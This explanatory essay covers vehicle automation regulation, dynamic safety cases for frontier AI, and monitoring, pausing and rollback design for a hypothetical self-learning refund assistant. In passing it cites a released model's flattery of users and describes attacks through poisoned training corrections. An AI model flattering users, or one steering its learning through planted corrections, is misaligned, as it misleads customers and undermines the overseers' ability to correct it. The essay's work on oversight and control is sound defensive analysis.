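Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it would be in "roughly one month", while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP it would be January 2027. January is almost certainly right, because the 1958 Agreement gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new Regulation. Regulation 156 took about that long to take effect, from June 2020 to 22 January 2021, and so did its latest amendments. The Global Technical Regulation has no such date, because each country has to write it into its own law.

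The rules rely less on fixed tests than most vehicle Regulations do. According to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, quoted with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they depend more on three other things:

- The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system.
- It must write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
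- It must monitor the cars in service and report what it finds.

The authority can run some tests of its own to confirm the safety case. The driving itself must be at least as good as that of a competent human driver.

Monitoring for deaths alone would be far too slow. The same AFP report puts the private robotaxi fleets of China and the United States at 8,000 vehicles. If they all ran the same software and each drove 150 miles a day, they would take about 185 days to cover 222 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Manufacturers therefore have to report less serious events as well.

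Someone has to decide which events count, and papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that this is difficult. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations warned that in heavy vehicles, sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. SAE wanted the guidance to treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify that. This is reasonable for a car that occasionally brakes a little late, but the manufacturer needs a lot of data to measure how often a rare problem occurs.

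In May 2026, the drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work, and it also wanted to improve the requirements for safety cases and monitoring. This suggests the countries haven't settled how large an update must be before an authority looks at the safety case again. Regulation 156 still requires a carmaker to check whether the old test results cover the updated car, and for a retrained driving network they usually won't.

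### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can go out of date without any update. Boeing made an assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS. If it had checked that assumption against evidence, its own simulator session would have shown that it was false.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes something like this for the most capable AI models. Each claim in a safety case is linked to measurements that could disprove it, an idea taken from self-driving cars. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and people decide whether to change the system or the argument. The paper's worked example is about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such a safety case might claim that a model can't complete certain attacks. That claim would no longer hold if a new version completed one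 in testing, or if outsiders showed that the old version could do so with better tools.

Clymer and colleagues also recommended in *Safety Cases* the same year that regulators keep monitoring a safety case after accepting it and be ready to withdraw their approval quickly. This matters because people often find new ways to use a model months after its release, even though its weights stay the same.

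The refund company could start with three claims:

| Claim | Measurement | When the claim needs review |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $50 | Payments in the bank record | A single larger payment |
| Few refunds go to customers who aren't owed one | Random audit of refunds | More than 3% unjustified in a month |
| Reviewers understand what the assistant tells customers | Two reviewers judge the same replies | They disagree on more than 10% |

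The third claim is easy to forget, but the audit is worthless without it.

This method can miss a problem that no claim or measurement covers. OpenAI could not have marked a claim about flattery as false in April 2025, because its release process had no such claim or measurement. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first argument still has to be sound. The testers' impression that something felt off was useful because it didn't depend on anyone having chosen the right measurement, so a safety case needs a way for such doubts to stop a release.

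### What to watch in the refund assistant

Different faults become visible at different speeds, so the company needs several kinds of monitoring.

| Signal | When it appears | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The refund program rejects many more requests | Minutes | Load the previous adapter |
| The refund rate moves sharply | Hours to a day | Pause learning and check for a sale or delivery problem |
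| Customers complain about refusals | Days | Review refusals of that kind |
| Random audits find unjustified refunds | Days | Pause learning and search for similar cases |
| The accounts show missing money | Weeks | Trace the payments to the adapter that made them |

Attacks need their own monitoring, such as a search for groups of similar corrections.

The audit matters most for mistakes in the customer's favour, which customers rarely report. Suppose a new fault makes 1% of refunds unjustified in a way that a reviewer would recognise. If reviewers check 100 of the roughly 2,860 refunds a day, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one unjustified refund on the first day and a 95% chance within three days (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company would pay about 86 unjustified refunds in those three days.

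The finance department's plan already lists results that would pause the weekly retraining. A system that learns continuously needs an automatic pause, because an hour's delay could mean thousands of further changes to its weights. The program that pauses it should be ordinary code that the model can't alter. It should also pause learning if the monitoring data stops arriving, since a broken monitor is easily mistaken for a lack of problems.

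Pausing learning does not withdraw the assistant, so customers keep using the current adapter, with any fault it has. The company can pause learning on weak evidence, because it loses only a few days of improvement. It needs stronger evidence to load an older adapter, and stronger still to send every customer to a human.

It should also set aside the corrections that arrived while the faulty adapter was in use. If the adapter paid too many refunds, most complaints that week came from the few people it refused, and training on those complaints would make it approve even more refunds. People should review that week's data before any of it goes into training.

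### What a rollback loses and what it can't undo

Suppose each adapter builds on the last, and a fault enters with release 40. The company notices it five weeks later, while release 44 is running. If the company goes back to release 39, the last good version, it loses everything the assistant learned from five weeks of corrections. If 250 of those 25,000 corrections caused the fault, the company loses 24,750 good ones along with them.

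A rollback also brings back old faults. If the corrections had removed one fault a week for five weeks, and each fault had caused 20 wrong refunds a day, the rollback would bring back 100 wrong refunds a day. That would be worse than keeping a new fault that causes 60, unless each of those 60 does more harm. If the company had found the new fault after one week, the rollback would have brought back only 20. The longer a company takes to find a new fault, the more old faults a rollback restores, and it may have no good version to return to.

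It can recover most of what it lost by retraining from release 39 on the good corrections. It first has to identify the bad corrections, and retraining produces a new adapter that needs all the usual tests. Airbus is in much the same position with the protection lost with L104.

An old adapter may also no longer work properly with the rest of the system. If the returns policy and the order-lookup program have changed since release 39, the adapter could apply the wrong deadline or misread a date. The company should therefore test the previous adapter every week with the current prompt, tools and documents. This costs little and avoids a surprise like the one airlines had when they ran short of data loaders.

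None of this works on copies that the company doesn't control. If it had let other retailers download the adapter and the main model, it could ask everyone to delete them, but it wouldn't know who had a copy, and some retailers would have trained their own versions from theirs. Authorities could ground the A320s because each aircraft has a registration and an operator who needs permission to fly, but downloaded weights have neither. Software that stops working without a monthly renewal would help with honest users, but anyone with the weights can run them with different software. Whoever publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that the release is permanent and test accordingly.

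A rollback also leaves the assistant's past actions in place. Suppose the faulty adapter paid 400 refunds it shouldn't have and refused 200 that customers were owed. If the company saved the release number with each decision, it can find all 600. It can apologize to the 200 customers and pay them, but it probably won't recover much from the other 400.

Delaying payment would give the company more time to correct mistakes. If it waits 24 hours before sending each refund, about $71,000 is pending at any time, and a fault it finds within a day costs almost nothing. Honest customers get their money a day later, which most would hardly notice. The company can't delay the conversation in the same way. Once the assistant has told a customer that a $400 refund is on its way, the customer may already have spent the money.
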